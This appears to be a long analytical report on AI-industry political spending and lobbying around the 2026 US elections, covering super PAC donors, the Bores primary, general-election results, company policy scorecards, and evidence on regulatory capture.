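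Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter it and also has an arm for each party. The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both support some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office reprinted. Their main dispute is over preemption, and even there they are not complete opposites.

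Sledge and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, report the largest known gifts. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes Sledge's findings.

| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
| Ben Horowitz | Leading the Future | $25 million | Personal |
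| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million in 2025 | Personal |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million | Personal |
| Anthropic | Nonprofit linked to Public First | At least $20 million | Company, not for use in elections |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the venture capital firm named after them, and Brockman is OpenAI's president. The three men and Brockman's wife together gave at least $75 million, more than half of the $140 million the network said it had raised by April 2026 (Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026)).

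Brockman gave to Leading the Future personally, so news reports that call it "OpenAI-backed" are inaccurate if they mean that the company paid. But his giving lets OpenAI benefit from the network without answering for it, much as a company can benefit from its trade association's letter.

Anthropic publicly announced its gift to the nonprofit Public First Action and barred the group from spending it on elections. However, if Anthropic pays for the group's policy work, the group can spend other donors' money on campaigns. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, so outsiders can't see how much other money it had or check that it kept Anthropic's separate.

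Meta used company money more directly in 2025, when it set up its own super PACs and committed tens of millions of dollars to them. One is for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, is for other states. They focus on state elections, whose winners may write AI laws. White's $79 million figure covers only congressional races, so it understates the industry's total election spending.

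The side that wants lighter rules raised more money, but it did not always spend more on candidates. By late June, groups calling for stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million on federal races and their opponents had spent $22 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Most of both sums went to a few races, and more than half went to one.

### The Bores primary

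Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for Manhattan's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to go to Congress. In November, Leading the Future named Bores as its first target. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, congratulated him the same day, saying in a press release (2025) that the attacks would strengthen his reputation on AI safety.

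By mid-February the network had spent $1.1 million on television advertisements and messages against him. A Public First committee then entered the race on his side with $450,000 (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). In March, each side gave journalists a poll that seemed to show its advertisements working, but the polls put different candidates ahead (Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*).

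Bores's supporters became a liability too. In a debate in early June, his main rival, fellow Assembly member Micah Lasher, suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology interests paying for his campaign (Fortune (2026)). Bores argued in an essay for The Nation that every other politician would judge from the result whether anyone could restrain AI at all.

Lasher won on June 23 with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had kept its chosen target out of Congress, but Lasher then told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

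The spending in this race is poor evidence that advertising defeated Bores. Bores's supporters outspent the network by more than two to one, Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had put $10 million into supporting Lasher.

### Adding up the Bores money

Published totals for the race range from $7 million to more than $29 million, mainly because they stop at different dates and count different groups. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a group that wants stronger AI rules, found $7 million in filings up to May. By early June, the total in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had reached $9.7 million, with $5.5 million for Bores and $4.2 million against him. Spending then almost tripled in under three weeks, and on the day of the primary, before the polls closed, The Verge (2026) counted $19.4 million for Bores and $8.15 million against him.

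Sledge's total, from campaign finance records, is only $21.3 million because it covers just the two main networks. Combining it with The Verge's figures gives a rough breakdown.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future, against Bores | $8.2 million |
| Public First, for Bores | $13.2 million |
| Other committees, for Bores | $6.2 million |
| Total | About $27.6 million |

The third row includes You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and a smaller committee called Dream NYC. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Using that figure would move almost $2 million from the third row to the second without changing the total. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reports the highest figure, more than $29 million, but it covers "AI and tech groups", which may be a wider category.

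More than a fifth of the money in the race came from committees outside both networks, and neither company is known to have paid for the advertisements. The breakdown therefore doesn't support Rogelberg's description of the race as a $27 million contest between two AI companies. Employees of both companies also gave to Bores. According to Transformer, by early June Anthropic employees had given him $186,000 and OpenAI employees had given him $57,500, while OpenAI's president was funding the attacks on him.

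### What the advertisements talked about

Many of the networks' advertisements barely mentioned AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The ad described him as a "Trump conservative" and "MAGA warrior", and its closest reference to AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune (2026)). In New York, Think Big attacked Bores over his former employer Palantir's work for immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, backs Leading the Future.

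Advertising on issues other than AI makes sense if the aim is to win the race and impress other politicians. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, though it had risen faster than any other. An advertisement about immigration may sway more voters than one about safety testing, and lawmakers know who paid for it. The voters who see it may not learn that the sponsor's real concern is AI law.

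Democrats were much more willing to talk about the industry. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. It cites estimates of $60 million in spending. The count is broad, since it includes advertisements linking Republicans to Elon Musk or Jeff Bezos, but some advertisements were about the super PACs themselves. One in North Carolina attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support.

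In a poll for Guardrails Alliance, about three-quarters of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio said they would be less likely to support a candidate they knew had received help from an AI super PAC. The group had an interest in that result, because it was running advertisements against such candidates. Few voters also know who pays for the advertisements they see. Even so, a candidate in a close race might reasonably prefer to go without the industry's help.

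### The November results

The networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First had put $50.7 million into primaries, but by October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and Public First only $1.1 million. Leading the Future ended up spending about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI.

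The main exception was South Carolina, where Democrat Annie Andrews, who called Republican Senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline", mounted an unexpectedly strong challenge and won. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham, by Stan's count. White gives a figure of nearly $4.1 million, and *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives $4.5 million, based on filings up to September. By any of these counts, it was the most the AI industry spent on a competitive general election race.

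The morning after the election, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) listed twelve competitive races with a declared winner. AI groups had spent money in nine of them, sometimes only during the primary.

| Race | AI group and position | Amount | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, for Graham (R) | $4.1 million | No |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | No |
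| Alabama 2nd district | Public First, for Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | No |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future, for Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | No |
| North Carolina 1st district | Guardrails Alliance, against Buckhout | $612,000 | Yes |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | No |
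| Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, for Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | No |
| Colorado 8th district | You Can Push Back, for Manny Rutinel (D) | $977,000 | Yes |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First, against Gabe Evans (R) | $600,000 | Yes |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Yes |

The conservative group Alliance for a Better Future ran a Kansas advertisement promoting AI and warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. In these nine races, about $7.6 million of AI money backed the losing side and $2.5 million the winning side.

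Groups that favour stricter rules did better, winning in four of their five entries in the table. But three of those wins came from opposing a Republican or supporting a Democrat in a year when Democrats took control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Public First lost in Alabama, where it backed a Republican. A candidate's party predicts most of these results better than the candidate's position on AI does.

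### How safe seats raise a success rate

A super PAC can report a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. If each row of the table counts as one bet, AI groups won four of eleven, or 36 percent. White's $79 million covered 59 seats besides these nine. If the groups had backed the eventual winner once in each of those 59, their record would be 63 wins out of 70, or 90 percent, with no improvement in close races.

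The true figure would be lower than 90 percent, because some of those other seats had competitive primaries. In Illinois, AI groups spent $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.1 million on Melissa Bean, who won. But many seats were like the Bronx district of Ritchie Torres, a Democratic incumbent whose general election was never in doubt. Think Big spent $1.1 million on Torres and more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary that he was leading by 15 to 20 points.

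Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives slightly different totals and separates the races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites and ten of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was therefore 91 percent, but its rate in the races where money could have mattered was 56 percent. The competitive races included Ohio, where Brown returned to the Senate although crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him.

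Safe seats also drew less money. White classed 105 of the 171 contests across both industries as safe bets, and they received only 18 percent of the money. The average was about $420,000 for a safe contest and $4.1 million for a competitive one. A safe incumbent may feel grateful for the support and will be in Congress to vote, but the win doesn't show that the super PAC can decide an election.

Two widely quoted figures for the share of money that went to competitive races seem to conflict. White put it at nearly three-quarters, and Sledge at only 5 percent. White counted both AI and crypto money and included primaries such as the one in Manhattan. Sledge counted only AI groups' spending on contested general elections, as a share of everything they had spent directly on candidates by late October.

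### The Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. Think Big and American Mission have sent nearly all their payments through two new Delaware companies, which makes it hard to tell who did the work. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* found that 96.8 percent of Think Big's spending had gone to Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4 percent of American Mission's to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were formed on the same day, a few weeks before the advertising began. By late October, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million.

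A June 10 filing by American Mission (2026) lists payments of $101,980 and $118,636 to Summit Ridge for text messages and media concerning Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican. Summit Ridge's address is a private mailbox in Reno, Nevada. The public can learn the candidate and the type of service from the filing, but not which firm actually sent the texts.

Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission on May 5, alleging that the two committees had broken the disclosure rules. Leading the Future says that its methods are legal. The companies may hide which consultants worked for the network, though the super PACs still report their donors. A consultant who also works for a candidate could help the network and the candidate coordinate illegally. The commission has not resolved the complaint. For more than a year, it has lacked the four commissioners it needs to open an investigation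 or impose a penalty (NOTUS).

### Whether the money changed lawmakers' behaviour

In October 2026, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports. His view carries some weight because OpenAI's president was one of the main donors, and he expressed it before the November losses. Shortly before the election, a spokesman for Public First claimed that Leading the Future's biggest backers were leaving it. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though its own candidate in Alabama had lost, and so had Bores.

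Leading the Future said in July that it aimed to build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions" (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)). By that standard, the candidates it backed in safe seats count as successes, because they will vote on AI bills whether or not they needed its help.

Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, thinks the spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wants them to expect an attack if they push for regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wants them to expect support. White made a similar point before the Manhattan primary, telling NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the result to influence other candidates (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

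Election results can't show whether that signal worked. The super PACs chose their races, and Leading the Future spent the most on Graham because she was in danger of losing. A link between its money and defeat therefore doesn't mean the money hurt her. A better test of the advertising would compare the Republicans it supported with similar Republicans who got no AI money and faced the same national mood.

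Legislators' fear of election spending is harder to measure, because its main effects are bills that nobody introduces and clauses that sponsors drop. Researchers could count the sponsors of strict AI bills before and after November 2025, when the network named Bores as a target, and check whether members with difficult primaries withdrew their sponsorship more often than those with safe seats. They would also need to interview legislative aides, since members rarely admit to dropping a bill out of fear.

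The evidence is mixed on whether this spending deters politicians from regulating AI. Lasher promised strict rules just after a super PAC spent $8 million against a rival with the same views, and the sponsors of the three federal bills in December left in place the state laws that Leading the Future wants Congress to override. But these examples include only politicians who were not deterred. They would not include a state legislator who saw the first advertisements against Bores in the winter and decided to leave AI alone. The network also ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns the size of the one against Bores.

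## Whether words match positions, and how far companies shape the rules

Most large AI developers say they support regulation, but most have also opposed or tried to weaken at least one bill that would have regulated them. This may be hypocrisy or a fair objection to a bad bill, and a list of positions can't show which. Measuring how much companies changed the law is even harder, because a law can match an industry's wishes without the industry having influenced it.

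### How scorecards compare companies

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, and its policy-engagement indicator records what each company has said about particular laws. In mid-2025, it covered seven companies' positions on the EU AI Act, state bills and preemption. Each entry is a short description with links to evidence, mostly news reports, company letters and posts on X. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety conduct, keeps a similar public record of their policy advocacy.

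The Future of Life Institute and AI Lab Watch sometimes read the same document differently. In its later update, the institute lists OpenAI as having no public stance on California's SB 53 and places the company's letter to Governor Newsom under preemption, while AI Lab Watch treats the letter as opposition to the bill. Neither label fits well, because OpenAI asked for a way around the bill's main duties without opposing the bill by name. The two also differ on Anthropic's letter about SB 1047, which the institute calls cautious support and AI Lab Watch calls neutral.

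Positions taken through trade associations are harder to score. On SB 53, the institute reports TechNet's opposition in its entry for Google but gives no stance for Meta, although Meta belonged to the CCIA, which had registered "oppose unless amended". On New York's RAISE Act, the institute writes that Meta opposed the bill "through multiple affiliated groups", but in Google's entry it describes two of those groups only as having "ties to" Google. A fairer scorecard would list each association's position separately, apply it to every member in the same way and note which members had publicly disagreed.

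Some entries also describe the companies' arguments loosely. According to the indicator, Meta objected to licensing in SB 1047, but the bill did not require a licence. The indicator also describes OpenAI as objecting to specific safety requirements, whereas the company's letter mainly objected to a state regulating frontier models at all. It notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba helped draft China's national standards for generative AI. An American company that helped write the rules for its own products would be more likely to be accused of regulatory capture.

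A company's overall safety grade is a poor guide to its conduct on legislation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral replied that the index penalises open models, whose safeguards the customer can choose, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That dispute is about how to make models safe and has no bearing on what Mistral told the French government about the AI Act.

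### The November statement against Anthropic

Anthropic has the best reputation of the large developers for supporting safety rules. Critics attacked that reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They write that the company "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and conclude that it "is not a safe AI company".

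The signatories include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholars Laurence Tribe and Lawrence Lessig. The Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had backed SB 1047, announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined them. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The signatories agree about Anthropic but not about AI. Nate Soares runs an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon belongs to a movement that wants AI to advance faster, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI. Tim Estes chairs the Alliance for a Better Future, which ran an election advertisement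 warning against AI regulation. One signatory could therefore take "self-serving regulation" to mean rules that are too weak, while another could take it to mean any rules at all.

The charge about pledges is largely correct, since in February Anthropic did drop its promise to pause. But "quietly" is unfair, because Jared Kaplan explained the decision to TIME. The company generally answers the charge of racing by saying that a careful developer at the frontier can do more for safety than one that has fallen behind. That argument can justify almost any speed, so its merit depends on the limits the company accepts.

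The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress gives some support to the lobbying charge, although the company had already offered to revise it when the statement appeared. Anthropic's record on regulation falls short of its reputation but is better than most of its rivals'. It had endorsed SB 53 while the other large developers stayed silent or sought a way around it, and had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws.

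The statement has consequences for Anthropic even if its wording is too broad. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Lawmakers who once treated Anthropic's support as a sign that a bill was strong now have well-known experts telling them not to.

### Supporting regulation but opposing the bill

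A company can support regulation and sincerely oppose a particular bill. The bill may contain a drafting mistake, as SB 1047's definition of a derivative model did. The company may also think that Congress should act instead of a state, or expect a better bill the following year. But supporting regulation in general does not commit a company to anything, and one that always prefers a different bill can keep its good reputation without accepting a new duty.

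The same ambiguity arises when companies support a bill. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts why AI companies do so, and the answers varied widely. One expert thought some companies sincerely put public health and safety first. Another thought large companies back rules when a competitor is doing something unpopular. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies want their existing practices written into law, which would spare them new costs and require competitors "to be operating at that level". Anthropic made nearly the same argument publicly a year later, when it told legislators that SB 53 would formalise what it and other large developers already did.

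A company's objection to a bill is more credible if the company proposes wording that would satisfy it and changes its position when it gets that wording. Anthropic did both on SB 1047. It listed amendments, won many of them and then judged the bill probably worth having. OpenAI asked for no changes, but that alone doesn't make its objection insincere, because no amendment could have turned a state bill into a federal one.

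The alternative a company prefers is more revealing. In 2024 OpenAI pointed to three federal bills that would not have required it to test a model or hold one back. In its 2026 blueprint, it accepted a federal review and liability for severe harms, which could cost it a great deal. Its old preference for federal rules will look more sincere if it now supports a bill in Congress with those duties, and more like a way to delay if it finds a new reason to oppose each such bill.

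Companies' private requests can also differ from their public ones. OpenAI's 2022 white paper for European officials and Anthropic's draft bill both came to light without the company publishing them, and both were less strict than what its chief executive asked for in public. Companies can again offer an innocent explanation, because a draft for Congress, unlike an essay, has to win votes. But a company that thinks its preferred rule can't pass can tell lawmakers so and still ask for it.

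Commercial interest doesn't always predict a company's position. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Restrictions would protect its sales from free competitors, but that doesn't explain its refusal by itself, because Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models and they signed. Anthropic may have been more worried about misuse, or the other two may have wanted to stay on good terms with Nvidia and the White House.

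### What counts as capture

People use "regulatory capture" to mean very different things. In the classic theory, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established companies seek strict rules that keep new competitors out. Later scholars also apply the term to industries that get weak rules or lax enforcement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a much wider definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, a single successful amendment from a charity could count as capture.

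The political scientist Daniel Carpenter set a higher standard of proof. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises his view that a rule matching one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture. Building on his work, Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that companies did not cause and good laws that they did.

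This standard excludes many popular accusations. David Sacks described the companies' request for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture, while opponents of the industry use the same phrase when companies defeat a bill. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some of these accusations, particularly those from companies that would gain from being believed.

### SB 1047 as a test case

The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and the veto that September could both be regulatory capture. Each gave large developers something they had asked for.

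There is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments. In a public letter, it asked Senator Wiener to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division and to stop the state from enforcing the bill's rules before any harm occurred. Within weeks, he removed the division and most of that enforcement. He might have made some of the changes anyway to win votes, but it is hard to believe that the letter made no difference.

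It is less clear that the amendments harmed the public. They removed most of the state's power to act against a careless developer before a disaster, but they also let the public read developers' safety protocols. Someone who thought the original bill would fail could reasonably prefer a weaker bill with a chance of passing.

Newsom's veto harmed the public if the bill would have reduced the risk of a catastrophe at a modest cost, and even Anthropic thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. But Newsom was already wary of overregulation, and he rejected some of the industry's main arguments. Nobody has shown that he would have signed the bill if Google, Meta and OpenAI had not opposed it.

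| Outcome | Did it match what companies asked for? | Did companies cause it? | Did it harm the public interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August amendments | Yes, mainly Anthropic's requests | Probably, in large part | Disputed |
| Veto | Yes, for Google, Meta and OpenAI | Unproven | Probably, if the final bill would have worked |

Neither outcome meets the standard on the public evidence. The governor's correspondence and interviews with his staff could change the verdict on the veto, since they might show which arguments he took seriously and whether anyone threatened to leave the state. The harm is harder to settle, because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, but innovation and competitiveness were also among the goals, and someone who puts those first could call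 the veto a success.

### What experts say about the channels of influence

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and staff of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They contacted nobody who worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. After discussing what companies wanted, they showed each expert a table of possible ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

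| Channel | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering debate towards particular risks or standards | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding details of a model | 9 |
| Status, such as deference to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
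| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Companies sometimes set the agenda through conduct that looks admirable. One expert thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the 2023 White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. California's SB 53 later supported this view by requiring safety frameworks much like the ones companies already published. Another expert complained that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they have more data and staff than a congressional office. Lawmakers can't avoid this problem by refusing to discuss the details, because they need them to write a workable law.

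Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared weak regulation or none, and only three interviews dealt with companies using rules to hold back competitors.

The counts show what a small group of informed outsiders noticed, not how much each channel changed policy, and the table the researchers showed them may have prompted some answers. The experts also spoke more than a year before AI investors began using super PACs on a large scale, so the low figure for donations is out of date. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of major AI events instead. It found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. News articles are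 good evidence that companies tried these methods but rarely show which ones worked.

### What companies cite to regulators

The theory of "information capture" holds that companies gain control over an agency's decisions by supplying more technical material than anyone else can produce or assess. Tran and colleagues tested part of this theory on a large public record of comments about AI sent to ten federal agencies.

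The researchers found 40 official requests for comment that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. After the researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign letters and files without readable text, 2,664 remained. They used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited. Measured against human readers on a test set, the model found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, and about 80 percent of what it extracted was correct.

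Their statistical model compares comments of equal length. The last column of the table shows each group's ratio multiplied by the model's estimate for a typical business comment, which is about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
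| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society group | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies and their associations divide the work, with companies writing from experience and associations making the legal case.

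In the study, 55.8 percent of all commenters cited their own work at least once, and 38 organisations accounted for more than half of all self-citations. Thirteen of these organisations were civil society groups, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations. Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3 percent were their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses. These figures contradict the paper's discussion section, which states that businesses most often refer to their own research. The researchers had expected businesses to do so, as food companies had in an earlier study of health policy. Businesses stood out for citing their own preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, which made up 64.1 percent of their self-citations.

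Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little sign of information capture. They also see a contradiction between companies' calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence those companies cite. Both conclusions go somewhat further than the data. A company that reports what its own safety tests cost may give an agency valuable information without citing anything. A comparison at equal length measures sources cited per page, but information capture depends on the total volume submitted, so a few very long comments with few sources could still overwhelm an agency. The researchers also left out attached reports, where some companies may put their evidence.

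The study can't show whether the comments changed anything, because many of the 40 requests have not led to a regulation. Research on other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have more influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may discuss a company's comment at length mainly to protect itself in court.

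### Safety as an argument against oversight

Companies can also use safety work to argue for less regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) borrow a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 while studying file-sharing services such as Napster. A company can design technology to avoid an existing law, or it can try to change the law. Wu saw lobbying as the main way to change it, but Yew and Judge argue that companies can also use safety techniques for this purpose.

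Their example of avoidance comes from the consultation on the EU AI Act, in which Google called for prioritizing technologies that protect personal data. Google noted that these technologies would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's requirements on datasets, or to give regulators direct access to the data. The technologies do give users some privacy, but they also remove one way for regulators to check what went into a model.

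Yew and Judge use tests of dangerous capabilities as an example of how companies can change the law. In 2023 OpenAI urged the government to help develop "nascent" methods of evaluation, and in 2024 Anthropic wrote that their immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". If lawmakers accept this, companies keep designing the tests and deciding what the results mean, and voluntary commitments take the place of detailed rules. Yew and Judge see a similar risk that companies will use open models to win exemptions.

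The argument that the science of AI testing was too immature for legislation was reasonable in 2024, since a law requiring a specific test might have required a useless one. But it supports flexible rules better than no rules, because a law can require a company to publish its test methods without prescribing them. The argument also has to stop applying at some point, so a company that makes it in good faith should be able to say what would count as mature enough. Anthropic later called for laws on testing and auditing, which suggests that it no longer thinks the science is too immature.

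Yew and Judge catalogue how these techniques could weaken oversight. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that companies adopt them in bad faith, and their examples don't show how often lawmakers were persuaded.

Mao, Richter and Katzenbach (2025), in *Strategising imaginaries*, analysed documents from 2017 to 2023 by companies based in China, Germany and the United States, and found the companies using broader ideas in a similar way. In this field, an "imaginary" is a shared picture of the future that a technology should bring. The researchers call "Responsible AI", "Trustworthy AI" and "AI for Good" hedging imaginaries, because companies use them to cope with political differences and regulatory pressure while protecting their own interests. Regulators, investors and customers can each interpret "Trustworthy AI" in the way that suits them.

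Companies spread these ideas through their own communications and through networks with other organisations, and adapted them to each country. An earlier version of the research, *Strategising Imaginaries of AI Governance* (2024), included "AI made in Europe" among the slogans, which resembles the case that Mistral's supporters made for lighter rules. The researchers argue that companies used such ideas to advance their policy recommendations. Documents can show companies using the ideas this way, but officials also wrote about trustworthy AI, and we can't tell from a shared phrase who took it from whom.

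### Whether large companies want rules that burden small ones

The accusation that large AI companies want regulation to crush small rivals goes back to Stigler's theory. It is plausible in principle, because a fixed cost matters less to a large company. If an AI law cost every developer $5 million a year, a developer with $500 million in revenue would spend 1 percent of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent. A start-up with $5 million in revenue could not afford to comply.

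The actual laws mostly exempt that start-up.

| Law or proposal | Which developers have the main frontier duties |
|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Those training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power |
| SB 53 | Those with a model above 10²⁶ operations and more than $500 million in revenue |
| RAISE Act, final version | Those with more than $500 million in revenue |
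| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Those with a model above 10²⁵ operations, by presumption |
| Great American AI Act draft | Those with more than $50 million in revenue |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Those with a model above 10²⁵ operations and $500 million in revenue |

Bargaining in California and New York also tended to exempt more companies, so these laws were a poor way for the largest developers to burden small competitors, if that was their aim. A company with $500 million in revenue is no longer a small competitor, though the thresholds can still hurt a medium-sized company that has just crossed them.

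The cost of computing power keeps small companies out of frontier AI far more than regulatory paperwork does. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly because training costs are high and serving each extra customer is cheap. One of the experts in the 2024 interviews thought that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. The paper plays down the danger of such lobbying even though emphasising it would have helped its case against a central AI regulator.

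The best evidence for the accusation comes from the fight over SB 53, in which the CCIA and two other business groups objected to exempting small developers. Google, Amazon and Meta funded the CCIA. But the three groups also opposed the bill as written, and asking for wider coverage is a good way to turn more companies against a bill. DeepSeek, a smaller company with a powerful model, was also a fair example in support of their objection.

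Rules on how people use AI pose more of a risk to small companies. The EU's high-risk duties depend on what a system does, so a small maker of hiring software can face them. Large companies did not campaign for those duties to hurt start-ups, and their associations asked for a delay. But in 2022 Google and Microsoft wanted the duties to fall on the businesses that used their models. Many of those businesses are smaller than Google and Microsoft, but they are mostly customers, not competitors. The public record better supports the claim that large developers try to pass legal burdens on to their customers than the claim that they use regulation to destroy their rivals.

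Rules on open models are the main exception, because a duty to prevent misuse favours companies that sell access to closed ones. Anthropic could gain from such a duty, but Meta, one of the industry's largest companies, had much to lose from it in 2024. Even here, then, the law would not simply favour large companies over small ones.

### What hidden lobbying leaves unmeasured

All of these findings depend on what companies disclose or someone else uncovers. US and European disclosure rules miss much of what companies ask for in private, and when a private warning keeps a bill from being introduced, there is no public record of it.

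The gaps probably make companies look more supportive of regulation than they are. A company has reason to publicise its support for a popular safety bill and to oppose an unpopular clause quietly. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Scorecards built on public statements can therefore reward silence, because a company that writes a frank letter of opposition gets a bad mark, while one that lets its trade association object may get no mark at all.

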